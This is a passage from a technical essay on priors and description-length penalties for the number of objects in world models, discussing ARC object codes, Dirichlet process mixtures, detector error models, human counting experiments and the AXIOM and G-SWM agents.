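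Even with that term, the total is smallest when the entire world is a single object. If the world W is both the prototype and the only instance, the total is K(W) + K(W | W) + c₁. This is only slightly more than K(W), because a very short program can print its input unchanged. For any other division of W into kinds and instances, a short program can print W by running all the separate programs and putting their results in place. By definition, no program for W is shorter than K(W), so dividing the world into objects can shorten the total by at most the few bits needed to join the programs.

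Dividing the description into a separate program for each object usually makes it longer, because the programs can't share what the objects have in common. Describing the positions of ten cups in an evenly spaced row independently takes 120 bits, while a single program needs about 12 bits for the first position and 6 for the spacing. A single program can also describe a handle once and use it for both cups and mugs. It models the table perfectly but has no entry for any particular cup.

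The proposed repair replaces prototypes with generating functions. A generating function Γ takes a string of bits and produces an instance, with shorter strings for more typical instances. For example, a generating function for oak leaves might produce an average leaf from an empty string and odder leaves from longer strings. All instances of a kind must also come from the same function. Under the earlier formula, a botany textbook about apples might count as close to an apple, because a program could turn the textbook's description of apple cells into an apple. But a function that generates both apples and textbooks has to describe paper and ink too, which makes it longer.

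To prevent one function from describing everything, the proposal limits the complexity of each function to less than θ bits. Functions can call simpler ones below them in a hierarchy, so the code can still describe complicated objects. The quantity to minimise becomes

Σ_i K(Γ_i | Γ₀, …, Γ_{i−1}) + ℓ(W),

where each term of the sum must be below θ, and ℓ(W) is the length of the input from which the top function produces the world.

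The loophole is that the input has no length limit. A universal machine, such as a Python interpreter, can run any program given to it as input. If one of the functions is a universal machine, its input can be the single program for the whole world. The total length is then K(W) plus the fixed length of the machine, and the division into objects disappears again.

Limiting the input as well would prevent this, but some parts of the world may be complicated but indivisible, and describing them takes a long input. A very small θ prevents any single function from containing a universal machine, but several small functions can call one another and form one together. Allowing only operations that are badly suited to building such a machine might work, but the proposal doesn't specify any such operations or a method for choosing θ.

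The same loophole defeats other attempts to give a description a fixed meaning. Suppose the designers write a chemistry simulator and let the system search only for a starting state that explains its observations. They know which numbers in the state stand for atoms, and they plan to find the cups by looking at those atoms. A detailed enough simulator can simulate a computer, so the search may settle on a starting state that contains a computer running a more compact model of the world. The atoms in that state would not correspond to any cups on the table.

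### Objects in ARC puzzles

A code that can't express a universal machine avoids this collapse, but it can describe fewer things. Sébastien Ferré has built such codes for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input.

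*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (Ferré, 2021) describes a grid as a background with objects stacked on it. An object is a point or a shape that fits in a rectangle. On a grid of height h and width w, its position takes log₂ h + log₂ w bits. Its colour takes log₂ 10 bits, and each side of length m takes 2 log₂(m + 1) + 1 bits. Choosing between a point and a rectangle takes 1 bit, and so does stating that a rectangle is completely filled. The code then gives the number of cells that the objects don't reproduce correctly and lists those cells as extra points.

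In one puzzle, a 12 by 13 input grid has a 2 by 2 yellow square on top of a 4 by 4 red one. Ferré compares two ways of describing it with a single object and prefers the red square, which leaves fewer cells over. Applying his code lengths to these and to the description with both squares, and leaving out the background and the number of objects, gives:

| Objects in the description | Bits for objects | Bits for leftover cells | Total |
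|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 21 | 148 (12 cells) | 169 |
| Red square | 24 | 52 (4 cells) | 76 |
| Both squares | 45 | 1 (no cells) | 46 |

The yellow square takes 21 bits and removes 51 bits of leftovers, so it belongs in the description alongside the red one.

A model for a puzzle has one pattern for the inputs and one for the outputs. Some details in the input pattern are unknowns, which the code fills in separately for each grid. The output pattern can refer to objects in the input. For this puzzle, the rule is to make a grid the size of the large square and swap the colours of the two squares. Ferré (2023), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, reports that the correct model takes 169 bits and each input grid takes about 79 more. The output grids take no bits, because the model and the input determine them completely.

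The search starts with a model that leaves both grids unknown. At each step, it tries adding an object, replacing an unknown with a more specific pattern, or replacing part of the output pattern with a calculation from the input. It makes the change that shortens the description most, and stops when no change shortens it. Ferré divides each side's description length by its starting value so that a large input grid doesn't dominate a small output grid. After the search, a pruning step removes details of the input pattern that aren't needed for prediction, such as a black background.

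This search made an average of 19 changes per training puzzle within a minute, while competing programs that tried every combination of operations could combine only three or four operations. The 2023 version solved 96 of the 400 training puzzles and 23 of the 400 evaluation puzzles. Many of its models used the same objects that appear in people's written instructions for those puzzles.

*MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) adds patterns for collections of objects and stores the number of objects separately from the objects, so the model can handle each independently. It also adds a broader search that can backtrack from dead ends, although the first greedy attempt found 54 of the 69 models that fitted all the examples of an evaluation puzzle. The system solved 15.1% of the evaluation puzzles and 7% of a private set. These results are evidence that the code can find usable objects, but they are not competitive,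 since OpenAI's o3, a language model, had scored 82.8% on ARC by the end of 2024. Ferré's language has no conditionals or recursion, which prevents it from solving some puzzles but also from expressing a universal machine.

Three examples are very little data for choosing a model, so Ferré minimises L(M) + αL(D | M), as if the system had seen each example α times. This is the same as a prior strength of λ = 1/α. Suppose an addition to the model takes 24 bits. With three examples and α = 1, it has to save more than 8 bits per example to lower the total. With α = 10, the value in the 2021 and 2023 versions, it has to save more than 0.8 bits per example, and with α = 100, the 2025 value, more than 0.08 bits.

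The factor α relaxes the penalty only on the part of the model that applies to all the grids, so it doesn't make every object easier to add. An object's position, size and colour in a particular grid are unknowns that the code fills in for that grid, so they count as data, and α multiplies their description length just as it multiplies that of the leftover cells they replace.

On 71 evaluation puzzles that some recent version had solved, lowering α from 100 to 10 lost no solutions, while lowering it to 1 lost six. A high α also lets the system record patterns that hold only by chance. In the puzzle with the two squares, the 2021 system recorded that every input grid has 12 rows, which was true of the three examples but not of the test grid. For 21 training puzzles, the 2025 system found models that fitted the examples but failed at least one test. Ferré traces most of these failures to contrived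 calculations that compensated for dividing the grids into the wrong objects, and suggests revising both α and the code for calculations.

The code lengths also determine where one object ends and another begins. Ferré lists a preference for full rectangles over irregular shapes among the failures of his 2021 system. In that system's code, an irregular outline takes 1.7 bits plus one bit for each cell of its bounding rectangle. On a 12 by 13 grid, a 6 by 6 shape with two cells missing takes 38 bits to outline. Describing it as a full rectangle with two points on top takes 27 bits, so the shortest description contains two spurious points. With a shorter code for outlines, the shortest description of the same cells would contain one object. Faas and van Leeuwen likewise warn that the encoding is "of great influence on the outcome".

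Similar problems remain in the 2025 version. It failed 62 training puzzles even though its language seemed able to express a solution. Of these, 21 needed a step that lengthened the description before a later step shortened it. Ferré suspects that some of the code lengths are wrong, especially those for dividing a grid into objects, which take too little account of whether cells touch.

MDL can also solve these puzzles without a hand-built code for objects. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) train a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on each puzzle by minimising the puzzle's description length. Their method solves 20% of the evaluation puzzles, compared with 15.1% for Ferré's system. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card and uses only gradient descent, without searching over alternative programs. However, it describes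 a puzzle with network weights and encoded numbers, not a list of objects that can be counted. Penalising each object would first require a way to find the objects in those numbers.

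## What prior should be placed on the number of objects?

The integer code used for the table corresponds to a count prior (a probability distribution over the number of objects, n) that falls as 1/n². A designer can choose a different count prior, and the choice matters most when a scene holds many objects or the system has made many observations.

### What each prior charges

If P(n) is the prior probability of n objects, the nth object adds log₂ [P(n − 1)/P(n)] bits to the description length of the object count. A negative value means that n objects are more probable than n − 1 under the prior.

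| Prior | P(n) | Charge for the nth object | 2nd | 10th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, q = 1/2 | (1 − q)qⁿ | log₂(1/q) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poisson, μ = 3 | e^(−μ) μⁿ/n! | log₂(n/μ) | −0.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Scale-invariant | proportional to 1/n | log₂[n/(n − 1)] | 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The geometric prior, also called exponential, lowers the probability by the same factor for each added object. Under a Poisson prior with mean μ, the nth object multiplies the probability by μ/n, so adding an object doesn't lower the probability until the count passes the mean, and each object after that lowers it by a larger factor. The scale-invariant prior suits a designer who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the count, since it gives 11 to 100 objects about the same probability as 101 to 1,000. Its probabilities add up to infinity unless the designer sets a maximum. With a maximum of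 1,000, half the probability lies above 23 objects.

These penalties are small compared with the 24 bits that describe an object's kind, position and attributes, but their effect depends on whether the code records the objects' order. A code for unordered sets saves log₂ n bits on the nth object. Under the Poisson prior, that saving exactly cancels the growth in the penalty, so with μ = 3 every object adds 24 − 1.6 = 22.4 bits, however many there are. Under the geometric prior, the number of bits added per object falls from 24 for the second object to 18.4 for the hundredth. A designer who wants to penalize every object in an unordered scene equally should therefore use a Poisson prior.

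In *Learning Hierarchical Object Maps Of Non-Stationary Environments With Mobile Robots*, Anguelov, Biswas and colleagues (2002) used a geometric prior to count the movable objects in an office. Their robot mapped a room with a laser at different times, and a program picked out whatever had moved. To estimate how many distinct objects N had produced these snapshots and how many shapes M the objects shared, the system fitted a model for each plausible pair and chose the one with the highest log-likelihood minus (35N + 15M). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 50 bits per object and 22 bits per shape.

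In one room, the robot made nine maps. The highest score went to four objects with three shapes, which was correct, although none of the maps contained all four objects. Adding the penalties back to the published scores shows that, on fit alone, the largest model tried would have scored highest, with seven objects of seven different shapes. The exact strength of the penalty mattered much less. With the penalty per shape kept at 15, any penalty per object between about 20 and 102 would have given the right answer. But the room was an easy case, because the system could only separate objects that stood at least 5 cm apart.

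### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process is a prior over ways of grouping observations, where each group stands for one object. After a camera has made i detections, the next detection joins an existing group of N detections with probability N/(i + α) and starts a new group with probability α/(i + α), where α is the concentration parameter. Starting a new group therefore takes log₂(N/α) more bits to encode than joining a group of size N.

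Adding up the chances of a new group over n detections gives an expected number of groups of about

α ln(1 + n/α).

For α = 1, the approximate expected number of objects is 6.9 after a thousand detections and 13.8 after a million (the exact sums are 7.5 and 14.4). This growth is reasonable for a robot that keeps entering new rooms, but not for a camera fixed on one table, because taking more pictures doesn't add cups to the table.

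*Object-based World Modeling in Semi-Static Environments with Dependent Dirichlet-Process Mixtures* (Wong, Kurutach and colleagues, 2015) uses this kind of prior for household robots, which have to infer from partial views how many objects there are and which object each detection comes from. The model divides time into periods during which nothing moves. Between periods, objects may move, disappear or arrive. The prior is practical here because nobody has to set a maximum number of objects and the system can assign detections one at a time.

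### Why a Dirichlet process finds too many clusters

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, showed that the inferred number of clusters can be wrong even with unlimited data and components of the right shape. Their data come from one Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is a mixture of Gaussians with standard deviation 1, with a Dirichlet process prior at α = 1 and a standard Gaussian prior on the centres. As the number of data points grows, the posterior probability of exactly one cluster goes to 0.

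In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison argue that the main cause of the inconsistency is how the prior distributes the sizes of the clusters, rather than the slow growth in the expected number of clusters. Suppose all 1,000 observations are in one cluster. Moving a particular observation into a cluster of its own adds about log₂ 1,000, or 10 bits, to the description length. But any of the 1,000 observations could be moved, so the claim that some observation sits alone carries almost no penalty. Most of the penalty on the cup in the unopened cupboard disappeared in the same way, because many detailed descriptions added up to one vague claim.

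The data also do little to penalize an extra cluster. In Miller and Harrison's example, moving one observation into its own cluster lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most about √2, which is enough to show that the posterior probability of a single cluster can't settle above 74%. They then add the groupings in which the small cluster has two, three or more members. Clusters of size k contribute in proportion to 1/k, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the weight of the one-cluster explanation stays bounded.

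The second paper covers many more cases, including Gaussians in any number of dimensions with standard priors on their parameters. It also covers the Pitman–Yor process, which generalises the Dirichlet process by adding a second parameter. It reaches a weaker conclusion, that the posterior probability of the true number doesn't converge to 1. All these proofs assume that α is fixed.

Miller and Harrison don't regard this as a defect of the Dirichlet process, which estimates the overall distribution of the data very well. The surplus clusters are usually tiny, so they barely change that distribution. In a world model, though, the list of objects itself matters. If one stray detection is listed as a cup, a robot that plans from the list may reach for a cup that isn't there.

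### Priors that can recover the true number

The most direct remedy is to put a prior on the number of components, K. Miller and Harrison (2015) call the result a mixture of finite mixtures in *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components*. The model first draws K from its prior, often a Poisson distribution that excludes zero. It then draws the components' shares of the data from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over proportions, and finally draws each component's parameters.

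The choice of prior affects the sizes of clusters as well as their number. Suppose 1,000 observations form exactly two clusters. A Dirichlet process gives a probability of about 13% that one of the clusters has a single member. If the model instead has two components and all possible cluster sizes are equally likely, the probability is about 0.2%. Under this second model, specifying that one cluster has a single member takes about 9 bits, and this number grows with the amount of data.

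Under a mixture of finite mixtures, the posterior converges on the true number of components under broad conditions. The data must come from a finite mixture of the assumed family, different mixtures must be distinguishable, and the prior must give every number a positive probability. Even then, convergence may fail, but only for a set of parameter values with zero volume. In a small sample of 250 points from three Gaussians, typical groupings under the Dirichlet process included tiny extra clusters, while those under the mixture of finite mixtures didn't. Algorithms for Dirichlet processes also work for mixtures of finite mixtures with little change, so convenience is a weak reason to prefer the Dirichlet process.

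A sparse finite mixture has a fixed, generous number of components and a prior on their shares that leaves most of them empty. The prior is again a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter determines how evenly the components share the data. With ten components and 1,000 observations, the average number of occupied components under the prior is 9.9 when the parameter is 1 and 1.6 when it is 0.01. Miller and Harrison cite a 2011 theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen, which implies that the surplus components' share of the data goes to zero in such mixtures. This doesn't guarantee the right number of occupied components, because a component with a vanishing share can still hold a few observations. Many researchers discard tiny clusters, but when Miller and Harrison wrote, nobody had proved that this gives the right number.

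A designer can also keep the Dirichlet process and put a prior on α, so that the data determine it. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the count could still be wrong. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that it can be right, under these assumptions:

- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near zero and has a sufficiently thin tail. A uniform prior on a bounded interval qualifies, and so does a gamma distribution with a high enough rate.
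- All components have the same known shape, which is positive on a bounded interval and zero elsewhere, such as a uniform distribution or a truncated Gaussian.
- The true components don't overlap at all.

Under the same assumptions about the data, a fixed α fails. Putting a prior on α works because the posterior for α shrinks towards zero, which makes new clusters less and less probable, but it shrinks slowly. With a flat prior and one cluster, α averages roughly 1/ln n, or 0.14 after a thousand observations and 0.07 after a million. For ordinary Gaussians, which are not confined to a bounded interval, Ascolani and colleagues proved the result only for data that are all identical.

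Simulations suggest that a prior on α isn't enough in practice. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) compared the models on 50 synthetic data sets, each with 500 points drawn from four components. The Dirichlet process with a prior on α overestimated the number of components most. For a scene with a limited number of objects, a prior on the number itself has the broadest guarantee and the better results. But like the other priors, it doesn't stop a model from adding extra components when the assumed shape of the components is wrong.

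### Counting one structure many times

A designer may unintentionally favour large numbers of objects by giving equal probability to descriptions that differ only in their labels. Suppose an image model has ten interchangeable slots, each either in use or empty, and all 1,024 patterns are equally probable. There are 45 patterns with two slots in use and 252 with five, so the prior probability is 4.4% for two objects and 24.6% for five. The same problem arises when setting the prior for neural models with an on–off variable for each slot. To make all counts from 0 to 10 equally probable, the designer should give each count a probability of 1/11 and divide that among its patterns.

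Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, describe the same problem for causal models, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Networks that express the same information form an equivalence class, whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. Classes with many members therefore gain probability that no evidence or prior knowledge supports. For instance, with three interchangeable hidden variables, a chain of causes can be labelled in six ways, but a network with no arrows can be labelled in only one. If every labelled network has equal weight, the chain is six times as probable as the network with no arrows.

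Da Costa and colleagues propose, as a direction for research, assigning the prior to classes of equivalent networks instead of individual networks. This would also shrink the search, since the number of equivalent versions grows rapidly with the number of hidden variables. They note that the usual measures of distance between models fail when the models have different variables.

Even if this remedy worked perfectly, the designer would still need a count prior. There are 572 labelled causal networks with one to four hidden variables and no loops, and 543 of them have four variables, so weighting the networks equally puts 95% of the prior on the largest size. Merging networks that differ only in their labels leaves 40 classes, of which 31 have four variables. Weighting these classes equally still puts 78% of the prior on four variables, because there are more ways to connect four variables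 than two. The designer therefore has to choose a probability for each number of variables first, then divide it among the classes of that size.

### Detectors that miss objects and invent them

Many robots build objects from the output of a detector, a trained network that labels objects in each image, rather than directly from pixels. Deciding which detections to accept requires a model of the detector's errors as well as the prior.

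Suppose the prior probability of a cup at a certain spot is 1%. If there is a cup, the detector reports it in 90% of images, and if there isn't, it reports one anyway in 5%. After one report, the probability of a cup is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

A second independent report raises the probability to about 77%. In bits, the prior is 6.6 bits against the cup, and each report adds log₂(0.90/0.05), or 4.2 bits, in its favour. An image of the same spot without a report subtracts 3.2 bits. One report and one miss leave the probability at about 2%, slightly above the prior.

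The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A shadow that triggers the detector in one frame will probably trigger it in the next, so fifty frames from a still camera may provide little more evidence than one. Treating the frames as independent would make the system almost certain of a cup that isn't there, and no reasonable count prior could correct the error. Errors in views from different angles are closer to independent.

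Wong and colleagues build such error rates into their clustering. Each detection may be a false positive, at a fixed rate, and each visible object may go undetected, with a probability that depends on its kind. They also assume that an object produces at most one detection per view, so two detections in one image must come from two objects unless one is a false positive. This keeps the system from merging two cups that stand side by side. But if the detector often draws two boxes around one cup, the same rule would make the system more likely to infer a second cup that isn't there.

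In practice, the error rates for a new environment may be unknown. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) introduces MetaGen, which estimates them without labelled images. It assumes that the objects in a scene stay the same between images, so any disagreement between detections comes from errors. Suppose a detector reports a cone and a cylinder in the first image, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in the second, and only a cone in the third. The likely explanation is that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the detector missed the cylinder once and once reported a sphere that wasn't there. Over many scenes, MetaGen estimates a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each kind of object, along with the contents of each scene.

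Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors. Each processed 75 scenes of 5 to 15 images. MetaGen's final accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 80.3% for accepting any object reported in more than half the images. A version of MetaGen with fixed, average error rates reached 80.7%. The advantage was largest for poor detectors. At one noise level, MetaGen was right 58.9% of the time and the majority rule 19.2%. MetaGen did better because it could reject a kind of object that the detector often invents and accept one that it often misses.

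*MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021), a later system, works with real detectors and places objects in three-dimensional space. It models the number of false detections in each image with a Poisson distribution. A real object can produce several detections, so two boxes may come from one object. The prior on the number of objects is geometric with parameter 0.9. Under the usual definition, each additional object divides the prior probability by ten, which adds 3.3 bits to the description length.

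They rendered 100 virtual rooms with up to three objects each, filmed each room in 20 frames, and used half the rooms for learning. The accuracy below is for the other half. It is the number of correct detections divided by the total number of correct detections, false detections and missed objects.

| Detector | Detector alone | With assumed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
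| RetinaNet | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The middle column uses the same count prior and three-dimensional model but fixes the error rates in advance. With Faster R-CNN, this did worse than the detector alone, because the assumed rate of invented objects was too high and the system left out real ones. DETR did produce many surplus detections, and with it the assumed rates worked about as well as the learned ones. A sensible count prior can therefore make results worse when the error model used with it is wrong.

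Both systems treat false detections as independent from image to image, and the simulated detectors were designed to meet that assumption. A real detector that mistook the same lamp for a cup from every angle would violate it. In a system that relies on objects staying the same, those repeated errors would then count as good evidence for the cup.

### How people judge the number of objects

Kemp, Jern and Xu (2009), in *Individuation, Identification and Object Discovery*, tested whether people's judgements fit a prior on the number of objects. Their model uses the scale-invariant prior with a maximum of 1,000 objects and assumes that every observation is a random draw from a fixed population.

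In the first experiment, 12 adults watched a robotic arm on a screen draw balls from an urn and put them back. The balls looked alike, but ultraviolet light could reveal a serial number on each. The first four draws all produced the same ball in one condition and four different balls in another. Participants then judged whether the fifth ball would be one they had already seen.

After four draws of the same ball, the model gives a 92% probability that the urn contains only one ball and a 96% probability that the fifth draw will produce it again. After four different balls, it gives a probability of about 89% that the fifth will be new. The participants' ratings moved in the same directions, and their confidence grew with each draw. A Dirichlet process can't produce this pattern, because its probability of a new ball depends only on the number of draws. With α = 1, that probability is 20%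 on the fifth draw in both conditions. The Pitman–Yor process can give different probabilities in the two conditions, but no setting of its parameters makes a new ball more likely with each new ball drawn.

This supports a prior over the size of a finite population, but not specifically the 1/n formula, since estimates under other count priors would also change when balls repeat. When participants had seen only one serial number, after either one draw or five, most rated all the possible totals about equally, whereas the model gave higher probabilities to small totals. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the flat ratings expressed general uncertainty.

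The same 12 people also made inferences about balls they couldn't identify. In one condition, they saw four white draws, all of the same ball, and four grey draws with no serial numbers. Drawing the two colors equally often suggests that there is one grey ball as well as one white, and the ratings for the total peaked at a low number. When grey draws were three times as common as white ones, the peak moved higher, as the model predicted, but didn't exactly match the predicted value.

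A third experiment, with 40 other adults, examined how the number of objects people infer affects what they learn about a kind. Participants saw eight draws of eggs from an invented species, all the same size and impossible to tell apart. Other objects in the urn suggested either that there were about four eggs or that there was only one. People led to believe there were four tended to infer a narrower range of sizes for the species, although the difference was only marginally significant. This inference is sound because eight sightings of one egg provide only one example of the species. A world model that counts each sighting as a separate object would become overconfident about both the number of objects and the properties of their kind.

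In *A nonparametric model of object discovery*, Little and Gureckis studied objects that people never saw. They filmed a real pendulum swinging in front of a pegboard and covered the middle of the picture, where one or two pegs caught the string and changed the swing. Participants marked the holes they thought contained pegs, without being told how many pegs there were. The covered region had 165 holes, and the analysis included 367 people, who each judged 26 videos.

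People chose exactly the right holes far more often than chance, and their wrong answers clustered near the right ones. They did better with one peg than with two. Little and Gureckis modelled the task with a Dirichlet process that groups video frames by the peg that the string seems to be swinging around, with α fitted separately to each person. The model was less accurate than the participants. It reproduced some of the difference between one peg and two, but explained little of why some one-peg videos were harder than others. Little and Gureckis didn't compare the Dirichlet process with other priors on the number of pegs. The experiment is therefore evidence that people infer hidden objects from physical effects, but not that they use a Dirichlet process.

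## How do existing world models keep the number of objects down?

World models that learn from video usually use simpler methods than computing a posterior over the number of objects. For example, a system may add an object only when an observation fails a test, or apply a multiplier to the loss for each step of a program. Each method penalizes objects, kinds, rules or steps, but penalizing one of these does not necessarily limit the others.

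### Growing a mixture, then merging it

*AXIOM* (2025) introduces an agent that learns simple video games from the screen and enlarges its world model as it plays. The model consists of four mixtures:

- The object mixture assigns each pixel to a slot, which has a position, a size and a colour.
- The kind mixture sorts the slots into kinds by colour and shape.
- The motion mixture holds patterns such as falling or moving left, which all objects share.
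- The situation mixture groups circumstances, such as an object's kind, its position and the nearest other object, and predicts the next motion and reward. Its components work as rules, for instance that a ball at the bottom of the screen brings a negative reward.

All four grow by the same test. For a new observation y, the agent computes the expected log-density ℓ_c that each existing component c gives to y, and compares the highest of these with the threshold

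τ = log p₀(y) + log α.

Here p₀(y) is the density of y under a component with no data. The observation joins the component with the highest ℓ_c if that value is at least τ. Otherwise, the agent starts a new component, unless the mixture has reached its maximum size.

Suppose α is 0.1 and an empty component gives y a log-density of −7 bits. The threshold is then −7 − 3.3 = −10.3 bits. If the best existing component gives y a log-density of −9 bits, y joins that component; at −12 bits, y starts a new one. An empty component spreads its density over every place and colour that an object might have, so p₀ plays the same role as the bits that encode position and attributes in a description-length code. The α term adds a fixed penalty.

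With the published values of α, that fixed penalty would be zero for a new object, 3.3 bits for a new motion or situation and 13.3 bits for a new kind. *AXIOM* presents the test as a deterministic version of the Dirichlet process, but the test omits the advantage a Dirichlet process gives to large groups. With α = 0.1 and an existing group of 1,000 observations, the penalty for starting a new group rather than joining the old one is 13.3 bits under a Dirichlet process, compared with 3.3 bits here. The agent therefore adds components more readily than a Dirichlet process would, and that prior already tends to produce too many.

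The detailed algorithm replaces the formula with a fixed threshold for each mixture. For objects, it finds the slot that best explains each of the screen's 33,600 pixels, then picks the pixel that is explained worst. If even that pixel clears the threshold, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it places a new slot on the pixel, refits the mixture and repeats, up to ten times. The model can hold at most 32 objects, 32 kinds, 500 motions and 5,000 situations.

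A single odd pixel can therefore create an object. This does little harm in the test games, because they consist of single-colour shapes without camera noise. With Gaussian noise, about two of the 33,600 pixels would be more than four standard deviations off in each colour channel, so the threshold would have to tolerate errors of that size. Each slot has a single average colour, so a cup with a white body and a blue handle would probably take up two slots.

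### Bayesian model reduction

If the agent only added to its model, it would end up with a separate rule for nearly every event. It therefore shrinks the model using a form of Bayesian model reduction, a method developed by Karl Friston and colleagues that scores simpler versions of a fitted model from its existing posterior.

Let p(θ) be the prior of the full model and p̃(θ) the prior of a simpler version, which might fix some parameters at zero. Both versions use the same likelihood p(D | θ). The evidence for the simpler version is

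p̃(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p̃(θ) dθ.

By Bayes's theorem, p(D | θ) = p(θ | D) p(D) / p(θ). Substituting this and dividing by p(D) gives the evidence ratio

p̃(D) / p(D) = ∫ p(θ | D) [p̃(θ) / p(θ)] dθ.

The right-hand side contains only the two priors and the full model's posterior, so computing it doesn't require refitting a model or using the data again. A ratio above 1 favours the simpler version.

As an invented example, suppose an image model multiplies a third cup's contribution to the picture by an amplitude a, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fixing a at 0 removes the cup. The ratio is the posterior density divided by the prior density, both at a = 0. If the posterior has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, the ratio is about 6, or 2.6 bits in favour of removing the cup. If the posterior mean is 0.5 with the same standard deviation, the result is 14.7 bits in favour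 of keeping the cup.

The formula is exact only when the posterior is exact. Suppose the true posterior for a has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, which favours removing the cup by 0.7 bits. An approximation that understates the standard deviation as 0.1 would instead favour keeping it by 3.2 bits. Methods that treat the unknowns as independent, as this agent's method does, often understate uncertainty.

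The agent merges components instead of fixing parameters at zero, and only in the situation mixture. Every 500 frames, it samples up to 2,000 of the situations in use, looks for pairs that explain each other's data well, and tries merging each pair. The merged component's counts are the sum of the pair's counts minus one copy of the prior, because both sets of counts include it. The agent then uses data generated by its own model to estimate a bound on the evidence for the next reward and the next motion, and keeps the merger if the bound doesn't fall.

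A small calculation with ordinary evidence shows why merging works. Suppose two situations each contain one event in which a ball reached the bottom of the screen and the reward was −1, but the balls landed in different places. The prior has one count for each of the rewards −1, 0 and 1. If the situations are kept separate, the probability of the two rewards is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If they are merged, it is 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6, because the first event adds a count for −1. Merging gains 0.6 bits. If one reward had been −1 and the other 1, the merged probability would be 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and merging would lose 0.4 bits. A merged situation also covers the places between the two events, so the agent can predict a penalty where no ball has yet landed.

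Reward enters this calculation as something to predict, not as a bonus for accepting a component, so merging avoids the distortion caused by rewarding a system for each instance in its model.

### Results after 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* compares the agent with BBF, a reinforcement learner without a world model, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. The table shows the total reward after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs of each game.

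| Game | Full agent | Without merging | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −87 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −67 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 165 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 141 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 197 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −45 | −96 | −55 |

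The full agent had the highest average reward of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. In Cross and Drive it did worse than both competitors, although the paper describes the agent's rewards as higher or on par in every game. It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

Merging raised the sum of the ten averages from 371 to 712, but 303 of those 341 points came from Gold and Hunt. In these two games the player moves freely in two dimensions, so a rule learned at one place is useful at many others. In four games the agent did better without merging. The largest drop from merging was in Cross, where the player has to cross a road full of cars. The agent seeks out situations it knows little about, and merging made it treat every safe step forward as the same familiar situation, so it had more to learn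 from collisions. Without merging, each unvisited spot on the road was still new to the agent, and it crossed more often.

Merging reduces the number of rules, and *AXIOM* shows a sharp drop in Explode. The agent doesn't merge objects or kinds, however. When the experimenters changed all the colours halfway through training, it added new kinds for objects it had already seen. In Explode, it created new kinds for the recoloured player and bomb, and classified the recoloured bomber as the old player. Making the agent ignore colour fixed this, but didn't help in Hunt and Fruits, where useful and harmful objects have the same shape.

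None of these tests compares the number of slots with the number of objects on the screen. If the agent represented the player with two slots that always moved together, it could still collect most of the reward.

### Presence variables

An older approach gives every candidate object an on–off variable for whether it exists. *Improving Generative Imagination in Object-Centric World Models* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in a video model called G-SWM. The model divides each frame into a grid, 4 by 4 cells in the published example, and each cell can propose one new object. The prior probability that a proposed object is present is 10^−10, so accepting it adds log₂ 10^10, or 33.2 bits, to the description length. Its depth, position, size and appearance add further bits.

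The prior probability of 10^−10 per cell works as a setting for the strength of the penalty, not as an estimate of how many balls there are. In one data set, every video has six balls, but under this prior the probability of exactly six objects in sixteen cells is about 2^−186. A prior that matched the data would make each cell's object present with probability 6/16, and each ball would then take 1.4 bits to encode.

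Lin and colleagues don't explain their choice of prior or compare it with other values, but the way the model scores images suggests a reason. It treats errors in each colour channel as Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting a channel completely wrong at one pixel adds a penalty of 1/(2 × 0.2²) = 12.5 natural units, or 18 bits, so correcting two such pixels is enough to outweigh the 33-bit penalty for adding a bright ball. The prior matters only for small improvements. Suppose an extra object corrects an error of 0.2 in one channel, which saves 0.72 bits per pixel. It has to correct more than 46 pixels to outweigh a prior of 10^−10, but only 10 to outweigh a prior of 1%. Because an image has thousands of pixels, small corrections can add up to outweigh a prior that sounds strict.

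During training, the network gives each candidate a probability q of being present. The penalty is the divergence between q and the prior. For a prior this small, that is approximately

33.2q − H(q) bits,

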